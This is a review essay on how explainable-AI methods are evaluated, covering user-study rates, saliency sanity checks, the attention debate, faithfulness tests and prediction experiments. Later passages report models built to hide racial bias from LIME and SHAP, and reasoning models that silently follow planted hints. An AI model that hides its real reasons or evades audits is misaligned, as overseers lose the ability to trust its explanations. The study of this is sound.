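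The effects generally went in the same direction for medicines and recipes, which the team took as a sign that general design principles may exist. This is weak support for the hidden factors, because the two versions had the same logical structure and differed mainly in vocabulary. None of the changes to the rules significantly affected accuracy, only speed and how difficult people found the task. The analysis covered just 367 of the 900 participants because the team excluded those who failed the practice questions. Without a matching experiment on doctors, nobody knows whether saving six seconds on the alien medicine task would lead to better treatment of patients.

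### How many researchers test explanations with people?

Three reviews have counted how many papers include studies with people, and their results range from under 1 percent to 22 percent. Nauta and colleagues read papers from twelve major computer science conferences. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, worked with a librarian to search Scopus, a large database of academic publications. Moshkovitz and colleagues made the third count.

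| Review | Papers counted | Method of counting | Share with a study of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nauta and colleagues | 312 papers introducing an explanation method, 2014–2020 | Researchers read each paper | 22% |
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 papers on explainable AI | Keyword search, then researchers read 253 papers | 0.7% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 papers on explainability, 2023–2024 | Language model answered questions about each paper | 11% |

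The 0.7 percent figure is almost certainly too low. Suh and colleagues searched only titles and abstracts, for phrases such as "human experiment", "user test" or "end-user feedback". Their list did not include "user study", the usual name for such an experiment, so they would have missed a paper that used only that term. They argue that even if the true share were ten times higher, 7 percent would still be bad.

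A more reliable result comes from the papers they read. After they removed 16 off-topic papers, 237 remained whose titles or abstracts suggested an evaluation with people. Only 128 of these (54 percent) contained one. Some of the others claimed that their method was explainable by design and needed no test. Of the 128 papers with an evaluation, 13 did not report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Many simply asked participants whether they found the method explainable, or had them compare its explanation with an obviously worse one. By the standards of Doshi-Velez and Kim, these are at best weak forced-choice tests.

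Nauta and colleagues searched paper titles for words such as "explain" and "interpret" and got 606 results. They removed workshop papers, tutorials and irrelevant work, then selected the 312 papers that introduced a method. A third of these offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning individual examples that looked convincing. Of the papers with a user study, 23 percent involved experts in the relevant field, or about 16 of the 312. The share of papers with some quantitative evaluation rose slightly over the years, but the share with a user study stayed at around 20 percent.

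A quantitative evaluation can still measure plausibility. Nauta and colleagues distinguish twelve properties of explanations, including correctness (their term for faithfulness) and coherence (agreement with what people already know or believe). Coherence was one of the two properties researchers measured most often. In 73 papers, researchers measured only one property, and it was often coherence.

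In 2021, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted four papers with "interpretability" in the title. None of them tested whether the method helped a person do anything. One paper compared heat maps by eye and concluded that its own were obviously better. Another measured how long a computer took to check statements about decision trees. A third scored heat maps by how well they covered the important features, and the fourth included a check that its method rated training examples as influential on themselves. Four papers are too few to represent the field, and the one about decision trees was mainly theoretical.

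The reviews in the table covered different conferences and defined the subject differently, so they do not show that user studies became half as common after 2020. Moshkovitz and colleagues also counted papers without new methods and left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common. Still, there is no sign that the proposals of 2017 made such studies routine in machine learning. In Moshkovitz and colleagues' sample, 56 percent of papers claimed to test faithfulness, five times as many as included a user study.

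Moshkovitz and colleagues conclude that researchers still treat the levels of evaluation as separate, and improve faithfulness scores without checking whether users benefit. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, had described a similar gap between narrow technical objectives and broad claims about use. Moshkovitz and colleagues want researchers to show that each computed measure predicts how well people do a particular task. Doshi-Velez and Kim had set a similar condition for proxies nine years earlier.

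### How do organisations judge explanations?

Companies that use explanations could in principle have collected the evidence missing from the research papers. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about 50 people at some 30 organisations. About 20 were data scientists who did not use explanation tools, and the rest described how their organisations used them. Most explanations went to the engineers who had built the model, to help them look for faults before release. The people affected by the model's decisions rarely saw the explanations. Most of the organisations that used explanations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that promotes good practice, so they were probably more interested in explanations than the average company.

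Bhatt and colleagues list eight uses, including explanations for loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators, and give the criterion each organisation used to compare methods. All eight criteria are computed quantities. For the loan officers it was completeness, which requires the features' scores to add up to the model's output. SHAP meets this requirement by design, regardless of who reads the explanation. None of the organisations used the kind of criterion an application-grounded study would measure, such as whether loan officers made better decisions.

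The interviews do include some informative explanations. One company analysed video of drivers' faces and trained one model to detect smiles and another to detect raised cheeks. Heat maps showed that the second model relied on the mouth, because people usually raise their cheeks when they smile. An insurer had less success when it tried to show customers which past drivers had most influenced their premium. The method kept selecting drivers with very unusual records, who influenced everyone's premium and resembled none of the customers.

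Practice may not have changed much since then. Of the 34 researchers and practitioners Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed, 12 percent had evaluated explanations with a user study, and 44 percent had compared them with expert knowledge. Nearly a quarter either had not checked whether the explanations were faithful or had assumed that they were. When choosing a method, 53 percent had considered how easy to implement or well documented it was, and 29 percent whether rigorous research supported it.

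The organisations that Bhatt and colleagues studied also generally treated expert judgement as the standard for a correct explanation. One company that worked with banks found that LIME's explanations did not match human intuition, but was satisfied with Shapley values, the type of score that SHAP computes. It may have chosen well, since LIME's results can vary with its random sampling. But a mismatch with intuition can also mean that the explanation is faithful and the model has learned something wrong. A hospital that chose its methods this way might have rejected the method that revealed the asthma rule.

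## Why does a convincing explanation prove so little?

Psychologists and philosophers had studied how people judge explanations long before computer scientists tried to explain neural networks. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed over 250 publications from this research and complained that most researchers in explainable AI ignored it and relied on their own intuition about what makes a good explanation. Miller and two colleagues had called this "the inmates running the asylum". People who know a model well are badly placed to judge what would help someone who doesn't.

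### What people accept

Miller reports that people ask for contrastive explanations: they want to know why one thing happened rather than another, even if they mention only the first. "Because she was hot" explains why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it closed, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, since being hot is a reason to do either. The right contrast can expose a fault in a model. If the pneumonia model's developers were asked why a patient with asthma has a low predicted risk, they could list her normal temperature and breathing. If they were asked why her risk is lower than that of an otherwise identical patient without asthma, they would have to mention the asthma.

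People also rarely want the complete cause of an event. They usually settle for one or two causes, and they find explanations with fewer causes more believable. Explanations that cite causes satisfy them more than explanations that cite probabilities. Explanation is also social, so a good explainer adapts it to what the listener already believes.

Designers could use these findings to make explanations clearer, but they could equally use them to write more persuasive notes that leave out the asthma. Miller accepts that if a system needs people's trust, a less likely but more convincing explanation may be better when it leads them to act in some positive way. That is defensible only if the system's decision is right, which is often what the user is trying to find out.

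In *The XAI alignment problem*, Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023) explain why plausible explanations persuade people. We assume that someone who gives sensible reasons has probably reached a sensible decision, but a model's explanation can look just as sensible when its answer is wrong. In the team's earlier study, neurosurgeons looked at heat maps from a model that graded brain tumours. They found maps that also highlighted irrelevant areas confusing, and preferred maps that missed part of the relevant area. But if the model had relied on an irrelevant area, a map that showed this would have been more informative.

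Pictures are especially persuasive. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) warn that a striking image can make people feel they understand a network even if the image is inaccurate. They advise researchers to be more sceptical the more intuitive a result feels, and to state what finding would prove them wrong. No finding could disprove the claim that units responding to particular features are "the foundation" of a network. A testable version would predict that disabling the units that respond to curves lowers accuracy on round objects, and that the drop is larger for units that respond more strongly.

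### Saliency maps from networks that know nothing

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) applied this kind of test to heat maps of images. They reasoned that a map cannot show what a network has learned if it stays the same after the network's learned weights are replaced with random ones.

Their model parameter randomisation test replaces a trained network's parameters with random numbers. The researchers began with the layer nearest the output and worked back towards the input, drawing a new map of the same image after each step. For Inception v3, a large image classifier, this took 17 steps. They also randomised single layers while leaving the others intact.

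Their data randomisation test shuffles the labels of the training images, so a handwritten 0 might be labelled 7. A network can still memorise these labels, and the researchers trained theirs until it matched over 95 percent of them. On new images it did no better than chance. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. They point out that if an explanation of a CT scan stayed the same after the diagnoses were assigned at random, it could not have explained how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

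To measure how similar two maps were, the researchers ranked the pixels in each by importance and calculated the correlation between the rankings, which is 1 when they are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. They did this both with and without the scores' plus and minus signs. They also used two measures of visual similarity.

| Method | How it scores the image | Result |
|---|---|---|
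| Gradient | How strongly the output responds to each pixel | Passed |
| GradCAM | The same idea, applied to the last convolutional layer, which gives a coarser map | Passed |
| Guided backpropagation | Gradient, but discarding negative values on the way back through the network | Failed |
| Guided GradCAM | GradCAM multiplied by guided backpropagation | Failed |
| Gradient × input, integrated gradients | Gradients multiplied by the pixel values, or by their difference from a blank image | Mixed |

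In the parameter test, maps from guided backpropagation hardly changed even when every parameter was random. With the two mixed methods, the signed correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. But the unsigned correlation stayed high and the outline of a bird remained visible, so anyone judging by eye would have missed the change.

Some explanation methods multiply each pixel's value by its gradient to get its score. In pictures of handwritten digits, the background is black, with a pixel value of 0, so its score is always 0. Only the digit can receive a nonzero score, so its shape appears on the map whatever the network has learned.

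The researchers also ran an edge detector, an image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no trained model. Its pictures closely resembled some of the saliency maps. People expect the evidence for "bird" to lie along the bird's outline, so they easily mistake a drawing of the outline for an explanation.

Passing these checks proves little. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes them as a necessary condition that even the most naive explanation method should satisfy. A program that generated random dots from the network's parameters would pass both, since any change to the parameters would move the dots. Researchers still use the checks. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the parameter test to its own maps.

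### The dispute over attention

A similar question arose about text. Many language networks contain an attention mechanism. The networks in this dispute turn each word into a list of numbers, h, which also reflects the surrounding words. The mechanism gives each word a weight, α, and the weights add up to 1. The network then bases its answer on the weighted average:

α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + α₃h₃ + …

Researchers often highlighted the words with the largest attention weights and presented them as the reasons for a model's answer. If this view is right, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should produce different answers. Jain and Wallace (2019) tested both predictions in *Attention is not Explanation*.

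For the other measures of each word's importance, Jain and Wallace used the gradient and the effect of deleting one word at a time. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. Attention and gradients had an average τ of 0.37 on film reviews and only about 0.1 on messages about hockey and baseball. In simpler networks that process each word separately, the average was about 0.65 on both datasets. Jain and Wallace suspect that agreement is lower in the other networks because they mix information from different words. If the numbers for "waste" also contain information about its neighbours, a large weight on them is partly a weight on those neighbours.

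Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights of trained networks. In one negative film review, the network had put much of its attention on "waste". Shuffling the weights among the words changed the output by a median of only 0.006, on a scale from 0 to 1. A computer search found weights that emphasised "was" instead and gave practically the same output. They argue that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the output. The main exception was recognising diabetes from hospital notes, where a few words strongly indicate the disease and moving attention away from them did change positive predictions.

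Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the results on agreement but disputed the experiments with altered attention weights. A network computes these weights with parameters trained jointly with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace had overwritten the weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained network would produce them. The average film review in the data has 179 words, which the network reduces to a single number, so it is unsurprising that many sets of weights give the same result. Finding another explanation also does not make the original one false.

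They proposed four tests of their own:

1. **Equal weights.** They trained networks that had to give every word the same weight. On one news task, the F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. On diabetes it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. If a network does equally well without attention, they argue, shuffling its weights proves nothing.
2. **Normal variation.** They trained the same network eight more times from different random starting points. For patients without diabetes the weights varied widely anyway, which makes Jain and Wallace's alternatives for those patients less impressive. On short film-review sentences the weights were fairly stable.
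3. **Transfer.** They gave the weights to a simpler network that looks at each word on its own. On film reviews it scored 0.863 with equal weights, 0.888 with weights it had learned itself, and 0.905 with weights from the original network.
4. **A trained rival.** They trained a network to copy the original's predictions while making its weights as different as possible. It succeeded, with an F1 of 0.906 on film reviews against the original's 0.902, although its weights could not move as far as those that Jain and Wallace's computer search had found for each text separately.

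In the transfer test, the simple network scored only 0.700 on film reviews when it used the rival's weights. On a task about anaemia, the rival's weights worked as well as the original's, probably because the two sets were more alike on that task. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention learns something meaningful about how words relate to the answer. But they concede that rival weights exist, and that this should worry anyone who treats attention as the only faithful explanation of a prediction.

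The transfer test is weaker evidence than it seems, because it shows only that the weights pick out words that help predict the right answer. A dictionary of emotional words might do the same for film reviews, without any connection to the network. Jain and Wallace's title claims too much, since they did not show that attention is always unfaithful. However, the reply does not show that it is faithful.

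Later work has not settled whether attention explains a model's output. *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) finds that the answer depends on the task, with better results for grammatical analysis than for classifying a single text. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asks why anyone who wants faithful importance scores would use attention when other methods exist for that purpose. Those methods also need testing, as the work on saliency maps showed.

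### How can anyone test faithfulness?

Asking people whether an explanation looks faithful doesn't show whether it is. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also reject testing explanations against reasons written by people, because the model may have reached its answer another way. A model that its developers call inherently interpretable needs the same tests as any other.

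Jacovi and Goldberg identify three assumptions behind existing tests of explanations. One is that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. Wiegreffe and Pinter relied on it when they treated a second network with the same predictions but different attention weights as evidence against attention as an explanation. The assumption can fail, just as two clerks can reach the same total by adding a column of figures in opposite directions. Another assumption is that when a model gives similar answers to similar inputs, it reasons about them similarly, so the explanations should also be similar.

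The remaining assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each contributes independently. Deletion tests, in which researchers remove the highlighted words and measure the effect, rely on this assumption. Suppose a model is 90 percent confident that a film review is negative, and an explanation highlights five words. The model's confidence falls to 88 percent without those words and to 87 percent without five words chosen at random, so the highlighted words matter no more than the random ones. A researcher who had not tried random words might have taken the two-point fall as support for the explanation. In practice, researchers would repeat the test on many reviews, because a one-point difference in one review could be due to chance.

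Words often don't affect a model's output independently of each other. If a review contains both "dull" and "boring", deleting just one may not change the output, even though the model uses both.

Another known flaw of deletion is that it produces inputs unlike the training data. Removing "waste" from "what a waste of time" leaves "what a of time", a phrase that probably never appears in a training set of ordinary reviews. If the model's confidence falls, the cause may be the missing word or the broken sentence. Leavitt and Morcos describe a similar problem with disabling units inside a network, since the rest of the network was trained with those units present. To avoid it, they trained new networks with a penalty on units that respond mainly to one class of image. The networks turned out to need such units very little.

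Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2018 that researchers test a saliency map by deleting the pixels it highlights from the training images and training a new classifier on what is left. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) used this test, and accuracy dropped sharply as more of the highlighted pixels were removed. The new classifier has trained on images with missing pixels, but it is not the one that needed explaining. Suppose the original recognised birds by their beaks and ignored the sky behind them. A faithful map would highlight the beaks, but it would fail the test if the new classifier learned to use the sky and did just as well without the beaks.

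Jacovi and Goldberg expect every explanation to fail some test of this kind, because an explanation simplifies the model and so must be wrong about some inputs. They want researchers to measure how faithful a method is for a given model, task and type of input, instead of looking for a single counterexample.

### Explanations that hide a bias

Dishonest developers can also exploit the flaw in deletion tests. LIME relies on altered copies of an input, which often look unlike real data. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built models that decide real cases by a person's race but switch to a harmless rule when they detect an altered copy, so LIME reports the harmless rule. SHAP also relies on artificial inputs and can be fooled in the same way.

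A developer can mislead people without tampering with the model. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, studied explanations that match a model's decisions closely but leave out its biases. Suppose a model refuses bail because of race, and race and postcode coincide for 95 percent of defendants in the data. A rule that mentions only postcode could reproduce 95 percent of the model's decisions without revealing that the model uses race. Lakkaraju and Bastani found that they could manipulate the trust that experts in the relevant field placed in a model by showing them misleading explanations. An explanation that agrees closely with the model can therefore still mislead readers, even those who know the subject.

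### Reasons that language models write

A language model's written reasoning can be more persuasive than a heat map because it reads like a person thinking. Anthropic tested whether such reasoning is faithful in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). The researchers asked models multiple-choice questions, then asked them again with a hint that pointed to a particular answer. If a model switched to that answer, the hint had probably caused the switch, and a faithful account would mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of such cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 percent. In the other cases, the model usually argued for the hinted answer as if it had worked it out from the question.

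In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin and colleagues looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting hints. They asked models, for example, whether one quantity is larger than another, then asked the question the other way round. Some models consistently answered yes to both, with a reasonable-looking argument each time. The rate of such contradictions was 13 percent for GPT-4o mini but only 0.04 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. Claude models therefore look unreliable when tested with hints but almost perfect in this test. The hint test detects a specific omission, while this one detects only cases where a hidden preference overrides the facts.

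Written reasoning may also be more faithful when the model needs it. METR, which evaluates AI systems, repeated the hint experiment in 2025 with hints too complicated to use without working through them, and the models nearly always wrote that work down. This suggests readers can learn more from the reasoning on hard problems than on easy ones, where a model can reach its answer without writing anything. All three studies tested models that newer ones have since replaced, so the exact rates may no longer apply.

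### When a faithful explanation does not help

Suppose a heat map passes every test and correctly marks the part of a brain scan that determined the model's answer. According to Jin and colleagues, the doctor must still recognise that the highlighted area shows tumour enhancement, meaning tissue that appears brighter after contrast dye is injected, and must know that enhancement indicates a high-grade tumour. The map contains neither step, and it could look identical for another model that might respond to the area's shape instead of its brightness. If the model relies on healthy-looking tissue, the doctor has no medical knowledge that explains why, and cannot tell whether the model has made a discovery or a mistake.

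Jacovi and Goldberg warn against using people's performance to measure faithfulness, since an unfaithful explanation can also improve performance. A deletion test measures faithfulness without involving people, so it cannot show whether anyone will do better with the explanation. Experiments are needed to find out whether higher faithfulness scores predict any benefit to users.

Akula and Zhu (2022) ran one such experiment in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*. They used only tasks in which attention weights agree well with other measures of a word's or pixel's importance, so Jain and Wallace's main objection did not apply. After extensive studies with people, they still concluded that attention was unsuitable as an explanation. However, the studies measured whether attention-based explanations increased people's trust in the model and reliance on it, and people can trust a model more without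 getting better at predicting what it will do.

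## Can people who see an explanation predict the model and catch its mistakes?

Predicting a model and catching its mistakes are separate abilities, and an explanation could improve one without the other. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested both in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. The team pre-registered its hypotheses before collecting data, so it could not adjust them to fit the results.

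### Four experiments with apartment prices

Every participant saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as its floor area and its distance from the subway. The researchers varied only the presentation of the model. It used either two of the eight features or all of them, and its coefficients, the numbers by which it multiplies each feature, were either visible or hidden. The two-feature model was:

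price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

For a 925-square-foot apartment with one bathroom, this gives $1,015,000, which participants saw rounded to $1.0 million. With one exception, the researchers used apartments for which both models gave the same rounded prediction. The groups therefore received the same advice, and systematic differences in their behaviour had to come from the presentation.

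In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then worked through twelve more. Those with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the selling price themselves. If m is the model's prediction, uₘ the participant's guess at it and uₐ the participant's own price estimate, the three outcomes were:

- **Simulation error**, |m − uₘ|. A low value means that the participant can predict the model.
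- **Deviation**, |m − uₐ|, on ten ordinary apartments. A low value means that the participant follows the model.
- **Correction of mistakes**, also |m − uₐ|, on two odd apartments that the model overprices. Here a high value is better.

Suppose someone expects the model to predict $1.2 million, sees it predict $1.5 million, and then makes their own estimate of $1.1 million. The simulation error is $300,000 and the deviation is $400,000.

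The odd apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms. One of them, which the researchers invented, had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula gives 3 × $350,000 + $726,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000, an implausible price for such a small apartment.

The table gives the main results. Each p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the presentation had no effect.

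| Experiment | People | Was the clear two-feature model easiest to predict? | Did people follow it more than the hidden eight-feature model? | Effect of visible coefficients on correcting the three-bathroom price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. New York prices | 1,250 | Yes (p < 0.001) | No (p = 0.5) | Worse (p = 0.003) |
| 2. Prices divided by ten | 750 | Yes (p < 0.001) | No (p = 0.63) | Worse (p < 0.001) |
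| 3. Own estimate first | 1,000 | Not tested | No (p = 0.38) | No significant difference (p = 0.85) |
| 4. Warning about odd apartments | 800 | Not tested | Not tested | Worse without the warning (p < 0.001), no significant difference with it (p = 0.996) |

The first result is unsurprising, since participants who could see the two-feature formula needed only two multiplications. The clear eight-feature model was harder to predict than any other, including the models with hidden coefficients, although the team had not planned that comparison.

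On the ordinary apartments, the model's average error was smaller than the participants' own, so following it would have improved their estimates. Yet people followed the clear two-feature model no more closely than the hidden eight-feature one. The first experiment had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of $50,000, so a much larger effect is unlikely. Participants reported a quarter of a point more confidence in the clear model on a five-point scale, but this did not change their estimates or recur in the second experiment.

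People who could see the coefficients stayed closer to the model's inflated price for the three-bathroom apartment. The other odd apartment was a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms that had sold for $649,000. The two-feature model priced it at $1.19 million. Seeing the coefficients made no significant difference to how far people moved from that prediction, but those who saw them made worse estimates of the true price. People with no model made better estimates than either group.

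### Information overload

In the third experiment, participants estimated all twelve prices before they heard of any model. They then saw the model's prediction beside their first estimate and could revise it. The researchers calculated the weight of advice, |u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|, where u₁ is the first estimate, u₂ the revised one and m the model's prediction. Someone who moves from $1.0 million to $1.2 million after seeing a prediction of $1.5 million has a weight of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. Participants did not give significantly more weight to the clear two-feature model than to the hidden eight-feature one. People who saw coefficients were no longer worse at correcting the odd prices.

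The team proposed two reasons for the change. The first was information overload. A screen full of coefficients may have distracted people from the apartment itself, whereas those who had already estimated its price had looked at it properly. The second was anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen or given. In the first two experiments, participants made their final estimate with their guess at the model's prediction still on the screen. Those who knew the formula had guessed high, while the others had guessed low, apparently because they assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout.

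The fourth experiment dropped the guessing step, so participants could not anchor on their own guesses. Half of them saw a red warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, and were asked to take this into account. Without the warning, visible coefficients again made people worse at correcting the price, so anchoring on guesses cannot be the whole explanation. With the warning, the difference between visible and hidden coefficients was no longer significant, and estimates improved overall.

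This fits the overload account but does not prove it, because nobody measured what participants had noticed. They may have seen the three bathrooms and accepted $350,000 for each as a reason for the high price, and the warning would have helped in that case too. Asking participants afterwards how many bedrooms the apartment had could distinguish between the two explanations.

The remedy is also harder to apply outside the laboratory. The researchers knew which apartments were odd because they had chosen them. They suggest training a second model to flag unusual cases, but such a model would miss some errors and flag some correct predictions.

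### Film reviews and incomes

A price formula is much simpler than the explanations researchers produce for neural networks. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested five kinds of explanation on two networks. One network classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used a table of personal details to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

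LIME was one of the five methods. Anchor gives a rule under which the network almost always produces the same output. Decision Boundary lists edits that would flip the output. Prototype is a network that classifies an input by its most similar stored example and shows the user that example. Composite combines the other four.

The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. In the forward simulation test, they studied 16 examples with the network's outputs and then predicted its outputs for new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and repeated the predictions. In the counterfactual test, they saw an input with its output and predicted the output for an edited version of the input, first without an explanation of the original output and then with one.

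Hase and Bansal took two precautions that matter for any such test. They showed explanations only for inputs that participants did not have to predict, because LIME displays the network's predicted probability, which would have revealed the answer. They also used equal numbers of inputs that the network had classified correctly and incorrectly. The film-review network was right on 81 percent of held-out reviews, so a participant who judged every review correctly but knew nothing about the network would have scored 81 percent in an ordinary sample, compared with 50 percent in the balanced one.

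Across the 2,166 predictions, only two improvements were statistically significant. LIME raised accuracy on the income data by 11.25 percentage points, from an average of about 71 percent, but its gain on film reviews was one point. Prototype raised accuracy in the counterfactual tests by 9.5 points, from about 63 percent. The 95 percent confidence intervals are about 2 to 20 points for LIME's gain on the income data and 1 to 18 for Prototype's, so the true benefits could be large or negligible. The paper makes 20 such comparisons, and at the usual threshold about one would look significant by chance even if no explanation helped.

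In one failure, the network rated a sentence that began "A bittersweet film" as positive, and Anchor gave the single word "bittersweet" as a sufficient condition for that rating. The edited version replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed two other words. Anchor's rule applied only to sentences containing "bittersweet", so it could not help anyone predict that the output would become negative. After seeing an explanation from one of the methods, participants answered correctly only 7 times out of 13.

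The students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output. Composite scored 5.1 on the income data but raised accuracy there by only a third of a percentage point. Across the counterfactual tests, ratings did not predict correct answers. For film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. A small link is possible, but researchers who only ask people whether an explanation is good will learn little about whether it helps them.

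### Huskies, leaves and foxes

In Hase and Bansal's tests, explanations always came in the second round, so practice could account for part of any gain. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2022) avoided this by assigning each person to only one condition. The study recruited 1,150 people online for three image tasks. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the model's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new ones. Some saw a heat map with each image they studied, but nobody saw one during the test.

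To calculate a method's utility score, the researchers divided the accuracy of people who had trained with its maps by the accuracy of people who had trained without maps, and combined the three rounds. In the last round of the husky task, people who had seen GradCAM maps were right 84.1 percent of the time, compared with 62.9 percent without maps, a ratio of 1.34. Another group saw maps that highlighted eye-catching parts of the image and were unrelated to the model, to check whether any picture would help by making people pay more attention.

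| Task | Utility of the six methods | Maps unrelated to the model | Methods significantly better than no map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf, with a model that relied on the background | 1.06 to 1.34 | 0.95 | GradCAM, occlusion, SmoothGrad |
| Two families of leaves | 1.05 to 1.13 | 1.02 | Gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients |
| Kit fox or red fox, with many model errors | 0.90 to 1.00 | 0.94 | None |

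Occlusion covers parts of the image one at a time, and SmoothGrad averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the image. The best method for one task could be poor for another. GradCAM was the most useful method for huskies but had the lowest score for foxes, and plain gradient maps were among the best for leaves but among the worst for huskies.

Colin and colleagues compared utility with faithfulness, which they measured with a deletion test. The relationship was weak and possibly negative. On the two tasks where maps helped, some of the least useful methods had some of the highest faithfulness scores. Six methods on two tasks are too few to show that faithfulness makes explanations less useful. The deletion test also has known flaws, so the result may be due more to the test than to faithfulness. But a developer cannot assume that an explanation with a better deletion score will be more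 useful to users.

Low faithfulness didn't explain the failure on foxes, and neither did visual complexity, which the researchers estimated by how well the maps compressed as image files. They favor the explanation that a heat map shows which parts of an image influenced the model's answer, but not which features of those parts mattered. If a husky map highlights snow, the viewer can look for snow in the next image. But if maps for both kinds of fox highlight the ears, the viewer still doesn't know which ear shape leads to which answer. Consistent with this, maps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike. The three tasks differed in many other ways, though, so this remains a hypothesis.

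### When language models explain themselves

A written explanation can state the rule that a heat map leaves out. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with follow-up questions of this kind. When an explanation seemed to settle a yes-or-no follow-up, people predicted the model's answer correctly about 80 percent of the time. How convincing people found an explanation was almost uncorrelated (0.01) with how accurately they could predict the model from it. The raters' judgements correlated with one another at 0.39, so disagreement among them does not explain this result. The experiment did not measure how well people would have predicted the answers without explanations.

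In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 volunteers a question and GPT-4's answer, and asked them to predict its answer to a variation of the question, first without its explanation and then with it. Accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 percent, a difference that could be due to chance, while confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some participants abandoned a correct prediction because of a plausible detail in the explanation that was irrelevant to the new question. The abstract reports that explanations consistently improve accuracy, but the results for people only weakly support this.

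Hong and Roth also gave the task to two language models. The weaker one gained about 30 percentage points from the explanations and the stronger one about 15. On the questions that people had answered, a language model's predictions agreed with theirs only about 60 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for coin flips. Replacing human participants with a language model would have made the explanations look far more useful to people than they were.

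This matters for the most favourable recent result. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested explanations from 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases. Five language models, including some of the 18, made the predictions. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanations achieved:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

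For example, an increase from 80 to 84 percent is 0.04/0.20, or 20 percent of the possible improvement. The 18 models scored between 11 and 37 percent. Perfect prediction was impossible because language models can answer the same question differently from one run to the next, as Herrewijnen and colleagues point out. But for one model that scored 36 percent, Mayne and colleagues estimated a maximum possible score of 78 percent, so inconsistent answers explain only part of the shortfall.

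Explanations written by other models that had given the same answer were slightly less helpful than the model's own, which suggests that models have some information about themselves that other models lack. Yet in 5 to 15 percent of cases, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

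### Is it enough to be able to predict a model?

Most of the human participants in these studies were not experts in the task, and they spent little time with the models, some of which were simple. Colin and colleagues' sessions lasted five to eight minutes. Hase and Bansal's income network had two layers of 50 units, and the apartment model was a single formula. It is unclear which way these limits bias the results. An estate agent might have noticed the third bathroom whatever else was on the screen. Someone who used a model every day might learn to read its coefficients without feeling overwhelmed, or might learn its behaviour so well that explanations added nothing.

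Simulation tests also need an output that someone can guess. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a model that summarises news and explains that it includes the key event in its summaries. A reader can infer that a summary of an article on the Paris Olympics will mention the opening ceremony, but cannot predict the summary's wording.

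More basically, being able to predict a model is not enough to use it well. A person who receives a model's advice already sees the prediction and needs to judge how far it is from the truth. In the apartment experiments, people with the clear two-feature model predicted it best, but their estimates for ordinary apartments were no better than those of people with hidden models, and they were worse at correcting the three-bathroom price.

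People can also catch a model's mistakes without being able to predict it correctly. Those who couldn't see the model's coefficients wrongly expected it to allow for the extra bathrooms, but they still corrected its price more than people who could see them. The red warning improved estimates without including any explanation of how the model worked.

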